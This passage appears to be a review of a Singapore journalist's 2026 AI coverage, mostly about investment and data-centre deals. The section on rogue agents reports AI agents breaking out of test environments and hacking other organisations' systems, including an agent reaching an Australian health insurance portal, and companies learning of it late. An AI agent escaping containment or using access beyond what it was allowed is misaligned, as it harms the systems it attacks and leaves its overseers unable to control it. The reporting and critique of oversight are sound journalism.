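Siew's AI news stories are usually about companies investing in Singapore or selling something there. *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October in Asia-Pacific expansion* (Siew, 2026) covers the American AI company's plans for the region. The Google deal, reported in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams, online threats* (Siew, 2026), also included tools to stop scams. Besides the four data centre operators, he wrote about a local test of direct-current power to make data centres more efficient and a US$24 billion Micron plant that would make more memory chips for AI.

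None of the 39 headlines from 2026 announces a new language model or a research result. The closest is about Google's Gemini app doubling its users in Southeast Asia. This makes sense for a small site in Singapore, because readers can get news of a model's launch anywhere, while few publications elsewhere will report which companies won 200 megawatts of data centre capacity.

### Rogue agents and AI safety

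In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Siew wrote at least three articles that discussed the subject.

The first grew out of a friend's question on Facebook about whether you are to blame if you ask an agent to book a spot at the gym and it tries to hack the gym's website. In *Businesses unleashing AI agents should prepare to answer for their actions*, Siew (2026) compared the agent to a dog that its owner has to leash in a public park. He said readers were right to wonder whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were announcing these escapes to show off. But he had no doubt that agents could act on their own, or that someone would have to bear the consequences if they did real damage.

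His advice to businesses was to find the agents that employees had set up without permission, give each agent access only to what its job requires, and start with those that can reach the most sensitive data. This is close to his 2013 argument that you can't protect a system you don't know. The advice is sensible, but both of his main sources were in the business of selling cybersecurity. Akamai supplied the figure that nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses their security, and the advice on access came largely from Alex Mosher, president of Armis, ServiceNow's cybersecurity arm, which helps companies track down such agents. Limiting access may also not be enough, since the agents that prompted the article had got past their makers' limits. Siew never quite answered his friend, because he didn't say how the law should divide the blame between the user, the employer and the company that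 made the agent.

By late September he no longer suggested that the companies were showing off. On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of the country's public health insurance scheme. In *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle for control*, Siew (2026) wrote that OpenAI had found the breach in August but told the Australians only on 10 September, in an e-mail to a general inbox. He argued that people should worry most about losing control of AI. In many of the cases, he wrote, the companies hadn't known what their agents had done until the targets told them.

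The Australian case supports the complaint about slow disclosure, but it supports the point about detection less well, because by Siew's account OpenAI found this breach itself. However, Chee (2026), in *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, a report in The Straits Times, dates the breach to June, so OpenAI took roughly two months to notice it. The experts in Chee's report blamed outdated defences as well as poor oversight, and urged organisations to use AI-powered security. The damage elsewhere was sometimes slight, and a few days later Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) described failed attempts.

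In his next article on the theme, *While focusing on rogue AI agents, don't forget looming quantum threat* (2026), Siew warned businesses not to let rogue AI agents distract them from quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption that protects digital transactions.

He has reported on AI rules more than he has argued about them. Early in 2026 he covered Singapore's new governance framework for AI agents as news. Techgoondu also runs policy coverage by others, such as Chng (2026), who reported in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* that organisations must notify consumers when they use personal data to train generative AI. In his August commentary, Siew left it to businesses to control their agents and proposed no new law. On the Australian breach, he wrote that whatever the government did next would be "instructive for AI safety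 in future".

Siew has no known position on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His 2024 article on AI fatigue mentions killer robots in its first paragraph as something AI might bring, "depending on who you ask", and then turns to laptops.
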